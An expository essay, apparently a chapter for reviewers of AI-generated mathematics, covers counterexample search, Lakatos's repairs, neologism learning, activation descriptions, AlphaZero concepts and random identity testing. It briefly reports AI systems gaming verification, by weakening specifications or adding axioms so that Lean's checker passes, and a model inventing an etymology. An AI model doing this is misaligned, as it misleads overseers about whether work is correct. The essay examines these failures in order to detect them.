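If a program can evaluate the claim, it can also search for counterexamples. QuickCheck, a library for the Haskell language, popularized generating many random inputs and checking the claim on each. Plausible does the same in Lean. Its page on Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, gives the example of a claim that two lists of the same length must be equal, for which the program finds the counterexample [0] and [1].

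A random counterexample is often messy, so these tools also shrink it. If the first firm that broke the chain rule had forty orders and six suppliers, the program would keep removing orders as long as the rule still failed. It could end at the three-order firm above, which is the smallest possible counterexample because the rule holds for any firm with one or two orders. A small counterexample is easier to check by hand and often shows the cause of the failure, which here is that A and B have different port spreads.

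Nitpick, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, looks for small finite structures in which a claim fails. Lean offered less when a developer listed its tools in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024). SlimCheck, the forerunner of Plausible, was the only one made specifically to find counterexamples. Some automatic provers could also suggest counterexamples for special kinds of statements, but one of them might ignore conditions it could not process. The reviewer should therefore recalculate any counterexample a tool reports.

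Random search depends heavily on how the program generates its inputs. A generator that draws the supplier shares and the port shares separately and multiplies them produces only firms in which supplier and port are independent. The chain rule holds for all of these firms, so even a million passes would be no evidence that it holds when supplier and port are dependent.

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, measured how well random testing finds faults in AI-written specifications (formal conditions on a program's output). For each sample input, their system checks that the right answer meets the conditions, then looks for a wrong answer that also meets them. It makes some wrong answers by altering the right one, such as by changing "true" to "false". The search found a fault in one specification, which required only that the list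 have a certain property if the program answered "true". A program that always answered "false" would have met this condition for any list.

They also tested the reference specifications in two published benchmarks. Random testing found problems with 13 of 189 specifications in the first and 18 of 161 in the second. Finding the 13 took nine minutes. A comparison using an AI prover took about eight hours and raised that count to 16.

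Three faulty specifications written by their own system passed the tests. They were too strict in rare situations, which the test cases, written by the same system, happened to miss. This is another reason for the reviewer to choose some of the test cases. Sampling is also a weak test of claims that something exists. If the report claimed that some division of the orders brings the firm's risk below a given level, a thousand failed divisions would not refute it. Where Feng and colleagues can prove a bound on the search, they avoid this problem by trying every possibility within it.

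Testing can find faults that a formal verifier misses. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes conditions written by Claude Opus 4.5 that were too weak or too strong. In each case the program met the conditions as written, so the verifier accepted it, but concrete tests exposed the mistake.

### What each response costs

When someone finds a counterexample, whoever made the claim usually wants to save it. Lakatos, whose term "monster-adjustment" came up earlier in connection with Bohr's helium lines, studied how mathematicians saved Euler's formula. He presented the history as a discussion in an imaginary classroom.

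One pupil answers the hollow cube by calling it a monster, not a polyhedron. Lakatos, quoted by Aberdein, called this monster-barring and described it as "sometimes deft but always *ad hoc*" redefinition. The formula survives, but nobody learns why it failed, and the next counterexample will require another redefinition. The word "polyhedron" also comes to cover fewer solids, which a reader who knows only the word won't notice. The supply-risk system could similarly exclude A, which has a single port, by claiming that the rule was always about "networked suppliers". But the rule fails again if half the orders go to a supplier with two equal ports and half to one with four, where it gives 5.66 instead of 5.33.

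Monster-adjustment keeps the object and reinterprets its parts. Kepler's star polyhedron gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if its faces are twelve star-shaped pentagons, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 if they are sixty triangles. Both counts are correct. The second may be the better interpretation, but someone who chooses it only because it gives 2 has not tested the formula.

Another response is to list the exceptions, by saying that the formula holds for all polyhedra except those with cavities, holes or ring-shaped faces. This is more honest, but the list may be incomplete. Poincaré compared it to putting a fence round a herd without knowing whether some wolves are already inside. An author can instead restrict the claim to cases where it certainly holds, but this tends to give up too much of the claim. The chain rule certainly holds if supplier and port are independent, but then it adds nothing to the system's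 second claim.

The response that Lakatos preferred starts from the proof. Cauchy's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Remove one face of the solid and stretch the rest flat. The sum for this flat network must be 1, because one face is missing.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays the same.
3. Remove triangles from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the sum again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

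The picture frame breaks step 1 because its surface still can't be flattened after a face is removed. The cube with a smaller cube on top breaks step 2 because a line from the outer to the inner edge of its ring-shaped face adds an edge without dividing the face. The theorem therefore needs to require that the surface can be flattened once a face is removed and that every line added across a face divides it. Lakatos called writing these conditions into the theorem "lemma-incorporation".

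This repair also has drawbacks. The theorem is longer and covers fewer solids, and anyone who uses it has to check the conditions. The conditions may also exclude more than necessary, since the flat frame with ring-shaped faces violates both and still has V − E + F = 2. Mathematicians later covered many of the excluded solids with the formula V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes through a connected closed surface.

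The same method works on the chain rule. If supplier i has share p_i and port spread s_i, the squared shares of its combinations add up to p_i²/s_i, so

1/S(X,Y) = Σ p_i²/s_i.

If every s_i has the same value s, 1/s factors out of the sum and the chain rule follows. The missing condition is therefore that all suppliers have the same port spread. With that condition the rule is true but of little use, because it was meant to help advise the firm on where to spend money, and the advice depends on how the suppliers differ. The system could instead use the formula for 1/S(X,Y), which needs no such condition. But that formula weights suppliers by their squared shares, which may change the advice, so the reviewer would have to recheck that part of the argument.

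### Telling a repair from an escape

The most useful check is to delete the new condition and see which step of the proof fails. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (Werndl, 2009) also distinguishes repairs by whether they are based on a proof. In monster-barring and similar repairs, people change the definition or exclude cases without examining any proof, so it remains unclear whether the claim is true even for the remaining cases.

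Werndl's example of a good repair is uniform convergence. Mathematicians once thought that the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions must be continuous. But the functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, converge to a function that is 1 at x = 1 and 0 everywhere else. Uniform convergence makes the claim true by requiring the functions to approach their limit at a common pace for all x. The proof needs this condition because it relies on a single function in the sequence being close to the limit at all points at once.

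A definition can be justified by something other than a proof. Werndl studied definitions of randomness and found that many are justified because they capture an idea people already had about the natural world. If the system narrows its definition, it could argue that purchasing managers have always understood the term that way. But this argument needs evidence from before the counterexample was found, and it does not show that the chain rule holds.

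The reviewer can also build a close variant of the counterexample, as with the suppliers that have two and four ports. A repair that fits only the original case will fail on the variant.

These checks matter more when an AI system repairs its own work, because it may look only for a version that passes. *ATLAS* (2025) reports that repeated error correction made AI-written conditions on programs progressively weaker. *FVSpec* (2026) warns that an AI can satisfy Lean's proof checker by changing the problem, for example by adding an axiom or altering the hypotheses. A reviewer should therefore compare the old and new statements and ask the system to explain every difference.

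### A conjecturing agent and a skeptical agent

Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that goes through a simplified version of Euler's story. Its data are surfaces divided into triangles, mainly spheres and tori (a torus has the shape of a ring, like the picture frame). Two tables of numbers for each surface record which corners bound which edges and which edges bound which triangles. From these tables one can calculate the Betti numbers, which are the part of homology that matters here. The number b₀ counts separate pieces, b₁ is twice the number of holes for the spheres and tori, and b₂ is 1 for a sphere or a torus. They satisfy

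V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂,

which gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the cube and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the frame. The task was to find both sides of this equation and relate them, using only the sizes of the tables and some standard quantities from linear algebra.

The conjecturing agent steers a program that fits formulas to the data and combines them into statements. The skeptical agent controls how much weight each surface gets. It can give tori more weight after the other agent has worked mostly with spheres, but it doesn't name counterexamples. An automatic prover tries to prove each statement. The conjecturing agent gets its largest reward for a proved statement that passes some checks against triviality, and the skeptical agent gets an equally large penalty. A round ends when a statement earns that reward, or after fifty statements.

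Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system and ran fifteen rounds with each version on spheres and tori:

| Version | Statements | With V − E + F | With b₁ | Proved statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 410 | 2.47% | 5.67% | 12.72% |
| Random errors in the proof score | 750 | 1.15% | 1.99% | 7.84% |
| No reward for proofs | 750 | 2.44% | 3.24% | 7.02% |
| No skeptical agent | 389 | 2.39% | 4.63% | 5.90% |
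| Formula fitting without learning | 750 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column gives percentages of the proved statements only. On these data, only the full system related the two sides of the equation. One of its statements amounts to saying that if b₁ is zero, then V − E + F is not zero.

They conclude that proof and a changing view of the data both help a system find valuable concepts, but the support for this is uneven. Three versions found V − E + F at almost the same rate. For b₁, the full system's 95% interval (4.5% to 7.2%) overlaps with that of the version without the skeptical agent (3.1% to 6.2%). The version without a reward for proofs mentioned b₁ about 24 times in 750 statements, and the full system about 23 times in 410, so the reward made the search more efficient but did not increase the number of mentions. The skeptical agent's contribution is clearest in the last column, where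 the intervals do not overlap.

The people who built the system contributed to the result by choosing the quantities it could combine and recognizing the Betti numbers in its formulas. Aggarwal and colleagues discuss the choice of data and call the result a proof of principle.

One of the system's failed conjectures was b₁ = b₂ − 1, which is true for spheres but false for tori. Another was b₀ = b₂, which it proposed when its data contained spheres, tori and collections of them. That equation is true for every surface in those data but false for a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside, which has b₀ = 1 and b₂ = 0. When the researchers added Klein bottles to the spheres and tori, the system found Betti numbers far more often.

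In a related task, each language model received the sphere and torus data and had to produce a formula it found mathematically interesting. Over six prompts with ten runs each, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the homology in 12 of 60 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra never did. With a seventh prompt that hinted at "invariants of shape", Fable 5.2 succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.6 in three, Opus 4.8 and Astra in one each, and GPT-5.2 Pro in none.

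Astra typically gave a correct formula that covered every row, so I wouldn't read this as a failure to find patterns. The researchers counted such answers as failures for not interpreting the numbers as topology, which the first six prompts had not asked for. The result does suggest that a model may describe data correctly without using the concept a mathematician would look for, even one that appears many times in its training data.

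### Counterexamples that come late

A search can fail because the first counterexample is very large. In 1919 George Pólya considered the statement that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it is false, and estimated that a counterexample lay near 1.8 × 10³⁶¹. R. Sherman Lehman found a much smaller one in 1960, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the first is 906,150,257. The statement fails for most n from there to 906,488,079, but a thousand random values of n below a billion would probably all fall outside that range.

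The Borwein integrals break their pattern much sooner, but the break is very hard to see. Write sinc(x) for sin(x)/x, and integrate the product

sinc(k) · sinc(k/3) · sinc(k/5) · …

over all real k. With one factor the integral is π, and it stays exactly π up to the factor with 13. When the factor with 15 comes in, it drops below π by less than 10⁻¹⁰. Majumdar and Trizac (2019), in *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals*, recount that people first blamed a software bug. A related family with an extra cosine factor keeps its value for 56 integrals and breaks at the 57th.

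Majumdar and Trizac explain the break with a crowd of walkers who all start at zero on a line. The first step takes each walker to a random point between −1 and 1, which spreads the crowd evenly over that interval. Later steps are also random, but at most 1/3 long, then 1/5, and so on. The integral is 2π times the density of walkers at zero. That density stays at ½ until walkers from the edges of the interval can reach the middle, because until then as many walkers leave any spot near zero as arrive there. The steps from 1/3 to 1/13 add up to at most 0.955, which is too short to reach the middle from an edge. Adding the 1/15 step brings the total to 1.02, and the density falls.

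The first seven integrals equal π, and the eighth differs from it by too little to show in nine decimal places. A reviewer who knew why the first seven equal π could still detect the difference by adding seven fractions.

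## Testing a concept that has no written definition

Some concepts exist only as numbers, so a reviewer has no written definition to compare with later uses. Such a concept may be a trained word, a set of variables that a program computed from a video, or a direction in a network's activations (the lists of numbers that each layer produces).

Several earlier tests still apply. The reviewer can hold the concept fixed by saving its numbers together with the exact network and layer they belong to. The reviewer can also ask for one input in which the concept is strongly present and one in which it is absent, and predict what the network will do with new inputs. Searching for counterexamples is harder, because someone must first put the concept into words, and those words may be wrong. The two demands on a definition, eliminability and conservativeness, need substitutes.

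### A word that only the model has learned

Models' concepts differ from ours, so the nearest human word for one may mislead us. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose giving such concepts new words. A language model represents a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method adds a word to the vocabulary and adjusts only its embedding, until prompts with the word produce answers like those in a set of examples. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent, which serves the same purpose as conservativeness in a written definition.

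In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model what its new words meant. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained one word for each of seven simple concepts, such as flattery or single-sentence answers. The 2,100 training examples for each word all contained a request for "a … answer", with the new word in the gap, and none described the concept.

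The model's description of a word could be pure invention. Hewitt and colleagues therefore introduced plug-in evaluation, which replaces the word in the prompt with the description and measures how much of the effect remains. This is an experimental substitute for eliminability, the demand that one can always translate a new term away. The score is

(result − normal behaviour) / (behaviour in the training examples − normal behaviour).

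For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2, a difference of 41.7. Gemma gave "statement" as one synonym for this word. Asking for "a statement answer" reduced the average to 7.0 sentences, a drop of 35.9, so the synonym scores 35.9/41.7, or 86%.

| Concept | Trained word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
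| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The best-known synonym, "lack", came from an informal trial with the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no exposure to the trained word, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models in the same way as the trained word, although to people the two words seem unrelated. Gemma's explanation for the synonym was a made-up etymology, in which the trained word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". A reviewer should therefore test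 the description a model gives and ignore the explanation that comes with it. The synonym may not be machine-only, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also leave things out.

### What plug-in evaluation can miss

The score of 127% for wrong answers shows a serious weakness in the test, because the description passed by causing a different kind of failure. The training examples answered questions incorrectly, but the description specifies random words, strings of characters and cut-off sentences. Another model rated the answers for wrongness from 1 to 10, and nonsense gets a high rating. Different behaviours can therefore have the same score, just as all Hill numbers agree when the shares are equal. Scores above 100% also raise the average, which would be 78% instead of 83% if scores were capped at 100%. A reviewer should compare the description directly with the word and use several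 measures, such as whether the answers are grammatical and on topic.

The descriptions may also fail to show what Gemma has learned about its word. Gemini wrote the long descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Those questions also asked for the kind of answer Gemma had been trained to give, so its replies could display the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's summary drew on how often the replies used "like". They do not assume that a model's descriptions are accurate, and plug-in evaluation can test whether a description works regardless of who wrote it. But because Gemini could have inferred the behaviour from examples, a high score is weak evidence that Gemma can report what it has learned.

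### Using, recognizing and describing a word

Later experiments suggest that a model can use a word without recognizing the trait it stands for, and that it can recognize the trait without being able to describe it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, asked models whether an answer showed the trait that a trained word stood for, and which of two answers showed more of it. They also swapped the two answers to check whether the model's choice stayed the same. Words trained only through requests for "a … answer", as in the earlier work, failed in 11 of 12 cases. Words trained on questions about examples passed in 17 of 18 runs and narrowly failed in the other.

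Africa and Holmes then trained words for reckless advice about extreme sports in three larger models. All three recognized the trait with at least 93% accuracy but described it poorly. Asked 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym, Qwen answered "imbalance" 24 times and "risky" four times. Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo mostly answered "entity" and "object", much as it did for an untrained word. A reviewer who only asked for the meaning might have concluded that two of the models had learned nothing, but having them compare new pairs of answers would have shown that they could recognize the trait.

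The model's answer also depends on how the reviewer asks. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes trained prompts for arithmetic, which also consist of numbers instead of ordinary words. When asked about such a prompt by itself, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When a list of numbers followed the prompt, as in training, the model often described the task exactly. But even then it most often misdescribed the prompt for adding one-digit numbers, even though that prompt gave the right answer 96% of the time.

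Combining words is another useful test, for the same reason that mixtures of simple cases make good counterexamples. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) separately trained one word for short answers and one for answers suited to children. When the two words were used together instead of alone, the score for short answers fell from 95.5% to 84.5%, and the score for answers suited to children fell from 69.2% to 23.4%, on the same scale as above. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with three words they trained jointly, so the failure may come from the training and not from the concepts.

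Plain English instructions did about as well as Park and colleagues' word for short answers (94.8%) and better than their word for children's answers (85.7%). Such instructions can't be written for a new concept that nobody can yet put into English, and a trained word may convey it only vaguely. For example, *Concept Tokens* (2026) reports training a word for a fictional tower in Montevideo. The model learned that the tower was a landmark associated with Uruguay, but when asked to complete a sentence about its location, it wavered between Montevideo and Buenos Aires.

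### Descriptions that rebuild activations

Many activation patterns have no trained word. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to answer questions about another model's activations, but a correct answer can be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the answering model may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. It may also answer from what it learned in training, and experiments in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) support this possibility.

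*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. After training, the rebuilt activations explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description with "mouse" and words related to it, then changed the activation to match. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. This is better evidence than a good reconstruction because it tests a prediction about a specific change in the output.

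A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate. In a separate experiment, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one pair of models starting from deliberately false descriptions. The rebuilt activations explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a pair that started normally, yet 99.3% of the claims in the first pair's descriptions were implausible. The reconstruction was probably good partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and the end carries much of the information needed. The two models may also have developed a code that only they could read.

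The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their descriptions contain false details, so they look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. These precautions are sensible, because reconstruction alone does not show that a description is true. A private code is less of a problem in plug-in evaluation, because the model that reads the description has not been trained together with its writer.

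### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many familiar chess concepts can be calculated from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

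They represent a concept by a list of numbers, v. In a given position, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse one. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same move in the two lines, they require

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every move, so v measures something that the better line has at least as much of. They look for the simplest v that meets this condition, meaning the one whose entries have the smallest total size. A check for emptiness is useful here, because a list of zeros satisfies the inequality and is the simplest of all. To exclude it, the calculation needs a further condition, such as a minimum difference between the two sides.

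Schut and colleagues then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. It trained on some examples and had to improve on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better match, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1% of what remained.

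About 17 of 1,000 candidate concepts would pass both filters. The first filter, which tests whether a concept can be taught to a student, is convincing because Schut and colleagues compared it with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped the student less. The second filter shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games. Grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely play, so a concept could pass without being new to them.

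Further evidence of novelty is that AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions in one layer, compared with 7,857 for human games. But this count gives a direction with almost no variation the same weight as the most important one.

The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

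| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before study and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula, applied to the reported changes, gives at least 0.32. That would make the gain less than three standard errors instead of about seven, which is still encouraging but much less certain.

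The main objection is that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level already search for unusual ideas. Their reply is plausible, but all four grandmasters studied concept puzzles, so the scores cannot rule out the objection. A better test would have some players study random AlphaZero positions first, as the machine student did, and then compare their results on the concept puzzles with those of the other players.

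The study also leaves open what the concepts are. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. Another puzzle for the same concept has an unusual pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board, and Schut and colleagues admit that the common idea is not obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards, so people may be able to learn part of a concept that nobody can yet define.

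### Variables found in videos

In an older example from physics, *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022), Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University trained a network to predict the next frames in videos of moving systems. They then estimated how many numbers, called state variables, are needed to describe each system at a given moment. A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, has four: the angle and angular velocity of each arm.

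The program estimated 4.7 variables for the double pendulum, a special case where the correct number is known, so it passed this test only approximately. Someone who did not know the answer might have rounded to 5, which is wrong. The program also found eight variables each for a lava lamp and an inflatable dancing figure, and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the correct numbers for those.

The researchers also could not say what all the variables meant. Two of the four variables for the double pendulum roughly followed the angles of the arms, but the other two did not match any velocity, energy or combination of known quantities that the team tried. When they restarted the program, it found a different set of variables, though the same number of them.

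Different sets of variables can describe the same system completely, so the program had not necessarily discovered unknown physics. If a and b describe a system completely, so do a + b and a − b, because anyone can recover a and b from them. Similarly, one network might learn the spread number as Σp² and another as 1/Σp², and both would contain the same information.

The number of variables is more informative because it doesn't change when one set is smoothly converted into another and back. To learn more, a reviewer can test the variables together instead of trying to name each one. For the double pendulum, the reviewer would check whether the four variables together determine both angles and both angular velocities in new videos. If they do, the variables describe the pendulum completely, even if none of them matches a quantity that physicists have named.

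## How much a run of passed tests proves

A reviewer might find that four variables predict both angles and both velocities of a double pendulum in a hundred new videos. How much these hundred passes prove depends on how the reviewer chose the videos and whether a theorem connects the tested cases to the rest. A short list of checks can settle what a concept is if the right theorem applies, but otherwise the passes support at most an estimate of how often the concept fails.

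### Properties that only one object has

A uniqueness theorem states that only one object has all the properties on a list. If someone proves that a coined concept has those properties, the reviewer knows what the concept is, even if its definition looks strange.

The real numbers are the standard example. An ordered field is a number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare by the usual rules. It is complete if every nonempty set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Dedekind proved that any two complete ordered fields have the same structure, and Mathlib's *Conditionally complete linear ordered fields* contains a machine-checked proof. The Lean community's tour of the Liquid Tensor Experiment uses this fact to show that the project defines the real numbers correctly.

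A set of tests that is slightly too weak can let in something very different. In *Real Analysis in Reverse*, Propp (2012) examines 18 familiar properties of the real numbers and finds that 11 of them force an ordered field to be complete. One ordered field that has some of the weaker properties but isn't complete contains a positive number ε that is smaller than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In this system, alternating series with terms that shrink to zero converge, as they do in the real numbers, and so do all absolutely convergent series. But the ratio test fails, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … has no limit. The three rules look similar in a calculus course, and a reviewer who checked only the first two could mistake this system for the real numbers.

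Combining properties can single out the real numbers even when none of the properties does so alone. The Archimedean property, that for every number there is a larger whole number, excludes ε. The fractions also have this property, but Propp shows that together with either of the two series rules it leaves only the real numbers.

Aleksandr Khinchin's axioms do the same for entropy. As Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, states them, they require that a measure of uncertainty

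1. changes continuously with the probabilities,
2. is largest when all outcomes are equally likely,
3. stays the same if we add an impossible outcome, and
4. obeys the chain rule, with an average weighted by the probabilities.

Only positive multiples of Shannon entropy meet all four. If we keep the first three and change the fourth, other measures become possible, including the logarithm of the spread number and the index 1 − Σp².

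The exact wording of the fourth axiom matters because Korbel gives a chain rule for the logarithm of the spread number that looks identical to Khinchin's but uses a different average. For spread numbers, that average is a harmonic mean weighted by the squared shares. For the firm with three orders, the rule gives 1.8 × 1.67 = 3, the correct value. *Beyond the Shannon-Khinchin Formulation* (2014) lists the axioms without writing out the average, so a reviewer who copied the list could pass the spread number by mistake.

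In the supply-risk report, the chain rule is one of the properties that single out the rival. *Entropy and Diversity* proves that the exponential of entropy is the only continuous measure that gives k for k equal shares and obeys the chain rule. A firm with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ shows why. Suppose the largest supplier divides its orders equally between two ports and the other two use one port each. The four combinations have equal shares, so their effective number must be 4. The chain rule then requires

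log 4 = log S(X) + ½ log 2,

which gives 4/√2, or about 2.83, for the suppliers, not the spread number's 2.67. This calculation never uses a formula for S. The same trick works whenever the shares are ordinary fractions, and continuity takes care of the rest.

A uniqueness theorem applies only if each property holds in every case, and no number of examples can establish that. Without continuity, for instance, other measures also obey the chain rule, and testing a thousand firms can't confirm that a measure is continuous. The reviewer should ask for a proof of every property on the list.

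### The theorem in *Gluons and Knots*

Guevara's paper of October 2026 contains a uniqueness theorem for the gluon amplitudes discussed earlier. The gluons' arrows form a closed polygon when laid end to end, and the amplitude is a whole number that depends on the polygon's shape. Small changes in shape usually don't affect the number. It can jump only at "walls", for example when a corner touches an edge.

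If a function is constant between walls, agrees with the amplitude for triangles and obeys the following laws, then it equals the amplitude for every polygon in general position (Theorem 1).

- When a corner crosses an edge, the polygon splits at the point of contact into two smaller ones. The value changes by the product of their values, with a plus or minus sign.
- When a corner straightens and bends the other way, the value with a right turn minus the value with a left turn equals the value of the polygon without that corner.
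- When three edges pass through one point, the value stays the same.
- Adding a very short edge multiplies the value by a known factor of −1, 0 or 1. This is Weinberg's soft theorem.
- Going round the polygon in the opposite direction changes the sign if the number of edges is odd. This is the reflection identity.

For example, a triangle and a convex quadrilateral both have amplitude 1 if we go round them clockwise. If we push one corner of the quadrilateral inwards until it becomes a left turn, the straightening law gives 1 − 1 = 0, which agrees with the four-gluon formula. Steps like this let us work out the amplitude of every other polygon from the known value for triangles. Checking each kind of polygon separately would soon become impractical, since there are already 3,424 kinds with seven corners.

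An amplitude twice as large would also have satisfied all the identities in the earlier checks. It would fail the corner-crossing law, because doubling every value doubles the jump but quadruples the product. However, a function that is zero everywhere satisfies all five laws, so the theorem also needs the condition on triangles.

Guevara used the theorem to support a new formula that calculates the amplitude by counting arrangements of knots. An AI system had proposed the formula's general form, but its version was wrong and Guevara corrected it. Under the theorem, the formula's origin doesn't matter, but someone has to prove that the formula obeys the wall-crossing laws. For one type of triple crossing, the paper gives only exact checks on polygons with up to nine corners, which cannot replace a proof for all polygons. GPT-6 Astra later found a different proof that avoids the wall-crossing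 laws, and a Lean version is available.

Even a complete proof for polygons in "general position" leaves out those that lie exactly on a wall. An argument about a polygon with a corner resting on an edge would therefore need separate support.

### Random tests of an identity

Random tests can also give strong evidence for an exact identity if both sides are polynomials. Suppose a claimed identity of degree d is false, and the reviewer substitutes numbers drawn independently at random from a set of N values. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, the two sides agree with probability at most d/N, regardless of the number of variables. A false identity of degree 20 passes one test over 1,000 values with probability at most 0.02, and three independent tests with probability at most 0.02³, or 0.000008.

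The system's claim that spread numbers multiply for independent distributions reduces to such an identity:

Σ x_i² y_j² = (Σ x_i²)(Σ y_j²),

where the sum on the left covers every pair of supplier and port. Its degree is 4, so one random test over 1,000 values would miss an error with probability at most 0.004. The chain rule contains logarithms, so the lemma doesn't apply to it.

The values have to be random, and the reviewer must draw them after the system has stated the identity. The equation

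x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 19) = 0

is false for almost every number, but true for every whole number from 0 to 19. A reviewer who tried small numbers by hand could see twenty passes in a row. The arithmetic also has to be exact, since rounding can hide a small difference.

The 0.02 is the chance that a false identity passes a test, not the chance that an identity that has passed is false. If nine in ten of a system's identities were false, up to 15% of those that passed one test would be false. Among those that passed three tests, the share would be below 0.01%.

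Rare and extreme values are less of a problem here, because a true polynomial identity holds for all numbers. But the argument may apply the concept to cases that the polynomial doesn't describe. Getting a polynomial often requires multiplying out a denominator, and the identity then gives no information about cases where that denominator is zero. It also gives no information about cases where the system uses a different rule, such as firms with a single supplier.

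### A function that is right almost everywhere

The next kind of guarantee allows exceptions. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld asked whether one should trust a very fast program that one can use only as a black box. One of their tests is for linear functions, which satisfy

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

The tester draws x and y at random and checks the equation. Both numbers must come from a finite system with addition, such as the whole numbers below a million, where counting returns to zero after 999,999. If the equation fails for a fraction δ of all pairs, and δ is below 2/9, some linear function agrees with f on all but at most a fraction 2δ of the inputs.

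Above that threshold, a high pass rate can mean little. For example, the numbers from 0 to 998, again starting over at the end, can each be rounded to the nearest multiple of three. The equation then holds for seven pairs in nine, even though rounding changes two numbers in three.

Below the threshold, the test shows only that f is close to a linear function. Suppose f(x) = x for every number below a million except 500,000, where f(x) = 0. A random test has at most a three-in-a-million chance of involving 500,000, so a thousand tests would almost certainly all pass. An argument that uses f(500,000) could still be wrong.

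For linear functions, the reviewer can use a remedy that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld call self-correcting. The reviewer draws a random number r and calculates f(500,000 + r) − f(r) instead of asking for f(500,000) directly. With r = 123,456, this is 623,456 − 123,456 = 500,000, which is correct. Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so both are probably among the many for which f is correct. The reviewer can repeat this with new values of r and take the most common answer. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) explains how to make the chance of error as small as one likes.

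This remedy replaces a question about a chosen case with questions about random cases, but MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* notes that it works only for certain classes of functions. It doesn't work for the spread number, because there is no general way to calculate one firm's spread number from those of two random firms.

### Plain sampling
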